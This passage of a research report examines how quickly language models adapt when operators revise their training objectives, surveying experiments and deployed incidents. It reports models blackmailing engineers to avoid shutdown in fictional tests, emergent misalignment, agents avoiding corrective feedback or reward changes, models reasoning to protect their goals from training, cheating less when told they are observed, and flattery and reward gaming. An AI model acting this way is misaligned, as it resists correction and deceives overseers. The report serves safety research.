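Users also disagreed about the remedy. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* describes a backlash against the warming. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that "Great question!" was appearing in responses where it hadn't before. If one group wants warmth and another wants brevity, every setting leaves someone unhappy. A company that responds to whoever is complaining loudest will go back and forth even if it measures instantly and never overshoots. Smaller corrections would reduce the swings but wouldn't satisfy both groups. Altman called letting users customise ChatGPT's style "the real solution",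 which would give each group its own target.

Scoring every version's warmth and agreeableness on the same prompts would help separate these explanations. With overshoot, the scores would swing around a level and gradually settle, whereas attachment would produce complaints after changes in either direction. OpenAI's public descriptions give the direction of each change but not its size. The August reversal could well have been a small overshoot, but the later revisions affect too many aspects of style to count as one oscillation.

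## How fast language models respond to revised training goals in experiments

OpenAI's notes on ChatGPT describe each change of tone but not how much training it took. In controlled experiments, researchers can count the examples and updates, and the results vary widely. One model adopted a new writing style after about three updates, while another model's political stances stayed almost unchanged after an entire training run.

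### Learning a preference and then its opposite

The three-update result comes from Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. Their method, SDPO, treats the user's next message as feedback on the model's last answer. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model adds an explanation, and the user complains. The training program gives the model the original request together with the complaint and recalculates how likely each token of the old answer would have been. The token's advantage is

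log(probability given the user's reply / probability without it)

The model gives the explanation a lower probability once the complaint is in its context, so the explanation's tokens get negative advantages and training makes them less likely. One reply therefore provides a signal for every token, rather than the single number an ordinary reward gives the whole answer.

In the main test, Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, wrote summaries. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, played a user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly answers. It also judged whether this user would prefer the trained model's answers to the original model's on 256 new prompts. With 16 interactions per batch, the trained model won over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions (about 3 updates) and over 95% after 200 (about 12 updates).

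In another run, the simulated user reversed its preference after 250 interactions, or about 16 updates, for instance from concise and casual to detailed and professional. The model then converged to the new style. Kleine Buening and colleagues plot this change and call it quick, but they don't state how many interactions it took.

In theory, learning a reversed preference should take longer than learning the original one. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the user's hidden reward. The two-action formula for policy gradients would then apply, so a model that took 16 updates to learn a preference from neutral would need 16 to unlearn it and another 16 to learn an equally strong opposite one. A real model with shared parameters and an adaptive optimiser could behave differently.

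The win rates probably make the learning look faster than it was. A judge that only picks the better answer doesn't measure how much better it is, and a summary one sentence shorter than the original model's might win every time. The simulated user also commented after every answer, and only on style, which real users rarely do. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 real conversations, about 3,100 updates raised Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, from 49.3 to 51.9. Qwen3-4B improved more, from 37.9 to 46.1. Those conversations came from many people with different wishes, and other models had written the answers.

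Putting the user's profile in the original model's prompt required no training and worked about as well as SDPO, although SDPO sometimes did slightly better.

The larger Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences in turn, with 500 interactions, or about 16 updates, for each. The simulated users disliked emojis, filler praise, or long and heavily formatted answers. Each earlier preference stayed strong as the model learned the next. Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated the users for this test because Qwen3-8B was too unreliable at simulating the more complex profiles.

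Retaining old preferences is useful only while they remain valid. In their survey of continual learning, Chen and colleagues write that continual alignment has to reweight competing preferences instead of treating everything the model learned earlier as equally reusable. Replaying old training data, a standard protection against forgetting, would help a model retain the three compatible preferences but would slow its adjustment to a reversed one.

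### Stances that preference training barely changes

After *pretraining*, the initial training on vast amounts of text, developers usually train a model in two more stages. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate example answers. *Preference training* then uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how each stage changes a model's stances on topics such as immigration and abortion. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. In each test, they asked 550 questions five times each and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

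Fine-tuning changed the models' stances early in training. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama was fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. That share came within the margin of error of its peak after 9% of the training steps. On Alpaca, a synthetic dataset of instructions, the same model became 15 points more supportive. Each shift matches the majority stance in the dataset, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples are neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca are supportive. Developers typically use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach political views.

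Preference training on two popular datasets had much less effect. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift as minimal to none, though some of their figures show larger shifts. On climate change, support rose by 20 points with PPO, 27 with SimPO, and 1 with DPO. SimPO and DPO both learn directly from stored pairs of answers.

The researchers suspected that the training data did little to change the model's stances because the better and worse answers differed mostly in style. To test this, they generated a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They marked the supportive answers as better in one version of the dataset and the opposing answers as better in the other. With the supportive version, the small Llama model's support for immigration rose by 53 points under DPO and 15 under SimPO, and did not change under PPO. With the opposing version, DPO moved the model only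 partway toward opposition, which did not become its main stance.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to DPO's dependence on the model's starting probabilities. Some of it may come from how log-odds convert to percentages. Adding 2 to the log-odds of a stance raises its share from 40% to 83%, but raises a 5% share only to 28%. An operator who tracks the share of answers would think the second revision had achieved less, even though the parameters may have moved equally far.

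PPO changed the model's stances least because it penalizes divergence from the reference model, and the stances shifted more when Bhatia and colleagues weakened that penalty. Lack of exploration may also have contributed, because the model seldom wrote answers opposing immigration, so training had few such answers to reward.

All these models are small, but the pattern may also hold for larger ones. Bhatia and colleagues cite *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a 2026 post by Engels, Conmy and colleagues, as evidence that fine-tuning determines much of the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini.

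### Returning to earlier behaviour

Retraining a model to do something it used to do can be much faster than teaching it something new. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares a language model to a stretched spring that pulls back towards its pretraining behaviour.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved three checkpoints from each run. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers written by later ones, and later checkpoints on answers written by earlier ones. In all 27 comparisons, the training loss was lower when the later checkpoint was trained on the earlier one's answers, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. This is weak evidence about speed, because the loss also depends on how predictable the answers are.

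In a second experiment, which measured behaviour directly, Ji and colleagues trained two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B, on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more of the first kind of training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. Most of the fall came early, and the scores then levelled off. Among Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the early fall was faster in larger models. It was also faster in models with more pretraining.

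This appears to contradict the two-action formula, in which longer training on the old objective makes the return slower. The training method explains part of the discrepancy, because Ji and colleagues trained their models to imitate examples, and imitation moves a confident model fastest. But that can't explain why the more heavily trained models ended up worse. If two models are each described by a single log-odds and follow the same update rule, the gap between them may shrink greatly, but their order can't reverse.

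Ji and colleagues explain the result by the amount of data behind each behaviour. They treat the model as a program that compresses its training data, and prove that adding a little new data worsens the compression of each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would worsen about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. The proof assumes a model trained on all the data together, but in practice the new data come last, and the order can matter a great deal. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the framework to individual training examples.

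*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports an OpenAI experiment in which a larger model also returned quickly to its earlier behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, after which it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. They then reversed the effect by training the model on correct answers. After 35 updates on secure code, with four examples in each, only 0.1% of answers on the main test were misaligned, a figure that came from a single ambiguous case. After the same number of updates on correct health advice instead, 0.5% were misaligned.

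The correction took 35 updates of four examples each, or about 140 examples, a small fraction of the 6,000 that produced the misalignment. But 6,000 was simply the size of the dataset, and fewer might have been enough to cause the misalignment. GPT-4o had also learned to behave well before the experiment, so the correction didn't have to teach good behaviour from scratch.

Wang and colleagues also found a mechanism that could explain the speed. They identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to characters, including one they call a "toxic persona". Training on bad code strengthened this pattern. Artificially strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models misbehave less. If a few such patterns control many kinds of answer, a small change to them can correct all those answers together.

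The repair was less complete than the main test suggests. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some kinds had not returned to their original level after 180 updates. Training on health advice had stopped most of the malicious answers, but the model was still more likely to write insecure code, the habit that caused those answers, than the model trained on secure code.

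### Following the revision outside the training cases

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a correction that worked on the trained cases but generalised poorly to others. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. At the time, nearly all the company's training against harmful behaviour used ordinary chats, while the tests involved an agent with tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

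Across three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime), Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered that rate only to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

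Three million tokens of a very different dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The quality of the answers mattered most. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%.

The effects of the two datasets differed most in cases unlike the tests. In separate automated audits, training on the test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such dilemmas. An operator who checked only the blackmail test would have wrongly concluded that the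 revision was complete.

Seemingly minor details can determine whether a correction carries over. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the ordinary chat training made the model improve faster on the agent tests, even though the tools were useless in those chats.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that gains from fine-tuning lasted through later reinforcement learning. That later training was also aimed at preventing harmful behaviour, so the finding doesn't show whether the gains would last through training for an unrelated goal.

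Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also works at Anthropic, so the company evidently did not consider the successful advice data a general solution.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents developed training methods to counter ten problems, including deception and flattery. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, though finding a good method took repeated attempts. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic cautions that the researchers did not test whether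 the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which an online learner goes through after every correction.

A revised training goal can also affect behavior outside its intended area. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers in one area at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance. In many cases the model became misaligned on unrelated questions too. Ordinary tests can miss this change early on. In the group's fine-tuning experiments with GPT-4o, the toxic persona pattern grew stronger when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

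### Why some revisions are so much faster

The table compares the experiments by how much training each change took.

| Study | Model | Change | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, simulated user | New writing style | 50 interactions, about 3 updates | Over 85% of comparisons won |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, simulated user | New writing style | 200 interactions, about 12 updates | Over 95% of comparisons won |
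| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, simulated user | Opposite style after 250 interactions | "Quick", no number stated | Old style reversed |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | Fine-tuning on WildChat | 9% of the run | About 38 points more neutral on immigration |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | Preference for supportive answers | 9,453 contrasting pairs across 11 topics | Support for immigration up 53 points (DPO), 15 (SimPO), 0 (PPO) |
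| Ji and colleagues | Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B | Reversal of tone or safety | 100 to 2,000 examples | Rapid fall, then levelling off |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Removal of emergent misalignment | 35 updates, about 140 examples | 0.1% of answers still misaligned |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Better conduct in test-like dilemmas | 30 million tokens of similar cases | Misbehaviour down from 22% to 15% |
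| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Better conduct in test-like dilemmas | 3 million tokens of advice | Misbehaviour down to about 1% |

The fastest changes were towards behaviour the model could already produce. Qwen3-4B could write concisely when its prompt asked for it, and GPT-4o had behaved well before it was trained on insecure code. Training only had to make the behaviour more common. A model that has never learned the behaviour the operator wants would presumably need far more data, but none of these experiments measures how much.

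The contrast between better and worse answers in the training data also matters. Bhatia and colleagues tested this directly by changing the data while keeping the method the same. With DPO, support for immigration rose by 2 points after training on the popular UltraFeedback dataset and by 53 points after training on pairs of contrasting answers. An operator who revises the criteria for preferred answers should therefore check how many pairs the new criteria would rank differently. If the revision reverses only 2% of the pairs, the other 98% still train the old behaviour or something unrelated.

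Whether a model learns from its own answers or from stored ones only partly explains how quickly it changes. SDPO produced the fastest change in these tests and PPO the slowest, although both used the model's own answers. SDPO turns each reply into a signal for every token and has no penalty for moving away from the original model, whereas PPO had one reward for each answer and a penalty that slowed the change. Stored examples also worked quickly in the experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Ji and colleagues, where the examples demonstrated the new behaviour directly. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning when both used the same prompts.

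Models also adapted quickly partly because the change tested was narrow. Qwen3-4B was tested on new summaries, but the task and the user's preference were the same as in training. When Kutasov and colleagues audited situations that the training had not covered, the test-like data failed.

The evidence from large commercial models comes from OpenAI and Anthropic and concerns misbehaviour that the companies wanted to remove. The academic experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters, and the only experiment that reversed a user's preference during training simulated the user.

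If rounds lasted five hours, as they do for Cursor's Composer, and each produced one update, 3 updates would take 15 hours, 12 would take two and a half days, and 35 would take just over a week. These are rough estimates at best. Composer's updates use far more data than those in the experiments, but its rewards come from users who mostly don't explain what they disliked.

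## Learners that anticipate or influence the operator's revisions

The tracking results in earlier sections assume that the learner does not affect when or how its objective changes. For example, a telephone line drifts or an experimenter swaps two rewards, and the learner reacts afterwards. But operators usually revise an objective because of something the system did, as Cursor did when Composer began making too few edits. The learner's current behaviour can therefore affect its later objective. If training also credits that behaviour with later rewards, the learner can learn to prevent unfavourable revisions or bring about favourable ones.

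### Interruptions that a learner doesn't learn to avoid

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies a simpler intervention, in which a person temporarily stops the system. Its example is a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down outside and bring it in, so it earns nothing. If each trip counts as one task, the average reward for going outside falls from 1 to 0.5, which is less than the reward for sorting. The robot therefore learns to stay inside, although the operator wanted it to fetch boxes.

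Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to make the interruption a temporary change in the robot's own policy, so that it doesn't look like part of the task. When someone presses the button, the robot follows a fixed interruption policy with probability θ and its usual policy otherwise. They call a learner *safely interruptible* if its usual policy approaches the best one for the uninterrupted task, even as θ rises to 1.

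Whether interruptions bias a learner's value estimates depends on how it updates them. Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another. Its update target uses the value of the best next action. An interruption changes which action is taken but not which is best, so it doesn't bias Q-learning's estimates. Sarsa, which is *on-policy*, uses the value of the next action actually taken, so its estimates include the effect of interruptions.

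A two-state example from the proof, with a discount factor γ of 0.5, shows the effect. In the first state, action A gives a reward of 1 and leads to a second state, where the agent can get 1 again. Action B gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent in the first state. Without interruptions, always choosing A is worth 2 and always choosing B is worth 1.8. If interruptions in the second state force the agent to take an action with no reward at least half the time, choosing A is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa comes to prefer B and never enters the state where it could be interrupted. Q-learning still prefers A. To avoid this effect, Sarsa only needs to compute its target with an action drawn from its usual policy instead of the one the interruption imposed.

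The proof requires a finite set of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that never stops exploring, so the agent must sometimes ignore the button. On one schedule that satisfies the theorem, it does so with probability 1/√n after n visits to a state, which is 10% after 100 visits and 1% after 10,000. The step sizes must also shrink towards zero, which rules out the constant step size needed to track a changing objective. Q-learning would probably remain indifferent with a constant step size, since its update target still doesn't depend on the forced action, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

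It also does not cover policy-search methods, which include the policy gradients used to train Tab. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all such algorithms can be made safely interruptible. They also set aside scheduled interruptions, where the operator would want the agent to prepare by finishing or securing its current work. When several agents learn together, interrupting them can change the joint policy they learn. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addresses this problem.

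The most important limit for this report is that the reward is correct from the start and never changes. *Interruptibility*, a wiki entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky on GreaterWrong, therefore treats interruptibility as one part of *corrigibility*, the broader aim of building an advanced agent that lets its creators correct their mistakes.

### Steering the process that sets the reward

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while trying to maximise it. In its running example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its reward function. The banker's reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's gives 1. The child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor". Asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either function.

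| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score under the banker's function | 9 | 10 |
| Score under the doctor's function | 0 | 1 |
| Function the child ends up with | Banker's | Doctor's |
| Reward it receives | 9 | 1 |

Asking the father gives a higher score under either function. The child still asks the mother, because asking her also selects the function that gives higher scores.

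Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the reward function it expects to end up with, averaged over the possible outcomes. A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment alone determine the reward function, so that the agent's actions affect only how much it finds out. Formally, there must be a fixed rule that assigns reward functions to environments, such that

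P(reward function | history) = sum over environments of P(reward function | environment) × P(environment | history)

If the parents always agree and the child doesn't know what they think, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled, and the process is uninfluenceable.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the flip, the agent can choose to swap the rewards but not the sides. The chance of ending up with the reward for a white win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose to swap, because it then earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

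In a gridworld experiment, an agent could ask its parents whether the banker's or the doctor's reward function was correct. Both parents would have said "doctor", but until the agent asked, it gave the two functions equal weight. It learned not to ask and went straight for the banker's money, which it valued at 4.9 after a small penalty for moving. Under the doctor's function, this earned −0.1, while going for the stethoscope would have earned 0.9. An operator would see a system that never responds to a correction because it avoids the feedback that contains it.

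The proposed remedy is to use the reward function that the process would have produced if the agent had followed some fixed default policy. The agent then can't gain by changing what people say, because the default policy determines the reward function. In the gridworld, an agent using this reward function went directly to the stethoscope. The remedy works only if someone can estimate what would have happened under the default policy, and designers must decide a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. That includes any system whose operator can revise its reward in response to its behaviour.

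A riggable process does no harm if the learner never exploits it, and whether the learner does so depends partly on how it evaluates plans.

### Which reward function evaluates the plan

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines *current-reward-function* agents, which evaluate future outcomes using their present reward function. Such an agent has no incentive to switch to an easier function, because switching would not increase its reward under the present one. But it may still try to prevent the operator from changing the function.

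Suppose an agent has time to gather ten rocks, worth 1 each. Halfway through, it will meet a user who changes its reward function so that only diamonds count, at 3 each, and it will then gather five diamonds. Avoiding the user costs it two rocks. (The figures are invented.)

| How the agent scores a plan | Meet the user | Avoid the user |
|---|---|---|
| By the rewards it will actually receive | 5 + 15 = 20 | 8 |
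| By the current function, expecting to switch to diamonds | 5 | 8 |
| By the current function, as if it would go on gathering rocks | 10 | 8 |

The first agent accepts the revision because the reward for diamonds is high. If that reward were 0.5, meeting the user would be worth 7.5, and the agent would avoid the user. The second agent avoids the user whatever the reward for diamonds. The paper calls this second design "TI-considering", for time inconsistency, and finds that in its own rocks-and-diamonds example such an agent keeps its initial reward function by avoiding the user.

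The third, "TI-ignoring" agent gives no weight to the revision, much as Q-learning gives no weight to an interruption. It meets the user only because a detour would waste time. This is the safest of the three designs for an operator who wants to make corrections, but the agent does not prepare for a change it could have foreseen, so it may be halfway through work that the new objective makes worthless when the revision comes.

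### Influence on users, and the short-horizon objection

A learner can also affect its objective through the people who provide the feedback. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) considers systems that change the data they will later receive, such as a recommender that drives some users away. It calls an incentive for such behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

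*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the Markov decision process so that a user's own reward function can change over time, partly in response to the system. Suppose a reader rates long articles at 0.5 and gossip at 0.3, but a month of gossip would raise the rating for gossip to 0.8. Over a year, if each item is scored by the reader's ratings at the time, a recommender averages about 0.76 by showing gossip and 0.5 by showing articles. If the original ratings are used throughout, gossip averages only 0.3. Using the original ratings protects the reader from manipulation, but it also ignores changes in taste that happen for good reasons. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences. It finds that common practice, including standard reward modelling, most resembles objectives that reward a system for influencing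 people's preferences or locking them in.

One objection is that most online training optimises only for near-term reward. Tab's reward covers a single suggestion, so gains from a revision next month don't count towards today's update. Suppose a behaviour lowers the reward by 0.01 now and raises it by 0.05 per decision, starting 100 decisions later. The discounted value of the later gain is about 0.00001 with a discount factor of 0.9, and about 1.8 with a factor of 0.99. In the terms of the *Hidden Incentives* paper, a short-sighted algorithm can hide an incentive that is present.

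The objection applies well to Tab but less well to agents rewarded in training for the outcome of long tasks, especially if the user's feedback during the task affects the final score. Choosing between trained versions can also reward slower influence than any single update does. For example, a company might train several versions on immediate clicks and keep whichever retained the most users over a quarter. And a recommender can change tastes without any incentive to do so, because showing people gossip makes them like it more.

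A language model might also consider the long term without any training signal that extends that far. Its training data describes how developers train models, and it can apply that information to its own situation.

### Models that reason about their own training

In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. They noticed this while reviewing transcripts of standard tests for the safety lab Apollo Research. They had not tried to elicit the reasoning, and it occurred in settings that did not mention training. GLM-5.3 seemed to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers intended, but Højmark and Newman warn that similar reasoning could preserve bad goals. Their best guess is that it grew out of reasoning about rewards during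 reinforcement learning.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the technical report released with the model in November. In the system card, Anthropic reported a single training episode in which the model considered how its answer might affect its own honesty after further training. The model appeared to dismiss this concern but still gave the answer that fit it. Anthropic did not judge the episode misaligned and saw no wider pattern of self-preservation, but it built a test for whether models protect their goals from training.

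*Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) groups the two cases under "sparks of scheming" and notes that the motives the models express are mostly benign. Benign motives are only partly reassuring to an operator who revises an objective, because a model that protects what it believes its developers want may protect what they wanted before the revision. Neither report shows that this has happened, or that the reasoning made any model slower to follow a revision.

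### Telling strategy from ordinary lag

Ordinary lag comes from the model's parameters. A saturated policy, for example, barely changes for a long time and then switches, whether or not the model predicts that it is being observed. If a model adapted its behaviour to protect an old objective, its response to a revision could depend on what it had inferred about its situation. It might drop the old behaviour promptly in tests but keep it elsewhere, or start dropping it before the revision because it predicted one.

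Testing whether a model behaves differently because it thinks it is being observed requires keeping the task the same and changing only what the model is told about observation. A gap between tests and ordinary use isn't enough evidence, because corrections often fail to generalise to new kinds of task. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind on Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. In an environment that tempted models to cheat, adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and the comparison involved no change of objective.

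An operator could run the same two prompts, one with the line and one without, on every checkpoint after a revision. Suppose the unwanted behaviour starts at 60% with both prompts. If it has fallen to 50% with both after ten rounds, the model is probably just learning slowly. If it has fallen to 10% with the line and 50% without, slow learning can't be the whole explanation, since the same parameters produced both figures. The line might still have acted only as a cue for caution, so the operator should include a neutral line as a control and track how the gap changes after the revision as well as its size.

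The test fails if the model suspects an evaluation in both versions. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of how this awareness changed the behaviour. Samples from ordinary use would provide a useful third curve, because the model has less reason to suspect a test there.

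It also helps to check whether training discourages the old behaviour at all. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. If the revised reward barely discourages the old behaviour, that is enough to explain a flat curve without assuming that the learner is acting strategically.

Influence on users requires a different comparison, because it changes the target rather than the system's behaviour. If people come to like what the system already does, the gap between behaviour and feedback closes, and the curve looks like a successful correction. An operator can detect this by keeping a random group of users on a fixed older checkpoint and asking them and the other users to rate the same outputs. If the two groups' ratings drift apart, that would show that the newer system is changing its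 users' tastes. Basing revisions on feedback from the older-checkpoint group would approximate the remedy of Armstrong and colleagues, since the current model can't influence those users, but they would never encounter its new faults.

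## Correcting a system that is already deployed

OpenAI and Cursor have published accounts of three faults that they had to correct in deployed systems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April 2025 update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter its users. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins through several later models. Jackson and colleagues describe two tricks that Composer, Cursor's coding agent, used to avoid bad rewards. Composer trains on new data every few hours. OpenAI's models also learn from users' feedback and from text that earlier models wrote, but only between releases, so their feedback loop is much slower.

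| | GPT-4o's flattery | The goblin habit | Composer's tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault reaches users | April 24–25, 2025 | November 2025 or earlier | Cursor gives no date |
| Operator notices | By April 27 | November 2025, but it seems minor until GPT-5.4 in March 2026 | No date; monitoring revealed the falling edit rate |
| Objective changes | Still under revision after the rollback | After the GPT-5.4 investigation; OpenAI gives no date | With each fix |
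| Behaviour changes | Late April 27 (prompt), April 28–29 (rollback) | Mid-March 2026 (a personality retired), then worse again with GPT-5.5 in April | Over later checkpoints |

### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

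Simple addition shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 below a frank one, and two new signals each score it 0.2 higher. With either new signal alone, flattery still loses by 0.1. With both, it wins by 0.1, although nobody has touched the primary signal. (The figures are invented.)

OpenAI's checks before release missed the fault. The results of its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests required for deployment measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. Users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to launch. Such trials rely partly on thumbs ratings, so this one partly repeated the bias of the new reward.

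OpenAI's first correction, made late on Sunday, April 27, was an edit to the system prompt, the text that the model receives before each conversation, and it changed no parameters. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that the old prompt instructed the model to match the user's "vibe", while the new one instructed it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee at first blamed the old prompt, but the company later confirmed that the "vibe" instruction wasn't the cause. The new prompt could help anyway, because an instruction can counteract a behavior whatever its cause. An operator can therefore change the prompt before finding the cause of a fault, but an improvement afterward doesn't show that the old prompt was the cause.

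On Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o. The old model already existed, but the rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users had the old model back overnight and that paying users would get it later on April 29.

The rollback restored the old behaviour but did not give the model a new objective. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said after the rollback that the company was still testing fixes and revising how it weighted feedback to put more emphasis on long-term satisfaction. Another update trained on the April mix of rewards would probably have flattered users too.

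### A reward for goblins

OpenAI first measured ChatGPT's use of "goblin" in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. It had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming at the time, but a larger rise with GPT-5.4 led to a second investigation, which found that "goblin" was concentrated among users of an optional "Nerdy" personality. Responses with this personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate in other responses.

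To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the answers with creature words. OpenAI applied this reward in training only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt.

We would expect that pattern if training shifted parameters that both conditions share. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds of a rare word multiplies its frequency by about the same factor, however rare the word was to begin with. Adding 1, for instance, multiplies it by about 2.7, whether the word started at one in 1,000 answers or one in 100,000. The 175% rise after GPT-5.1 corresponds to adding about 1.

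OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 then used creature words less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

Employees noticed this while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt. Willison (2026) quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

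The instruction works only where a product includes it. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, an online post, quotes the model-comparison site LM Arena, which does not send GPT-5.5 the instruction and still saw the creature words in its traffic. The post also reports small tests that suggest a side effect. Asked ten times whether goblins are good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" every time without the Codex prompt and "good" every time with it. The Codex prompt contains a lot of other text, so the goblin line may not be the cause.

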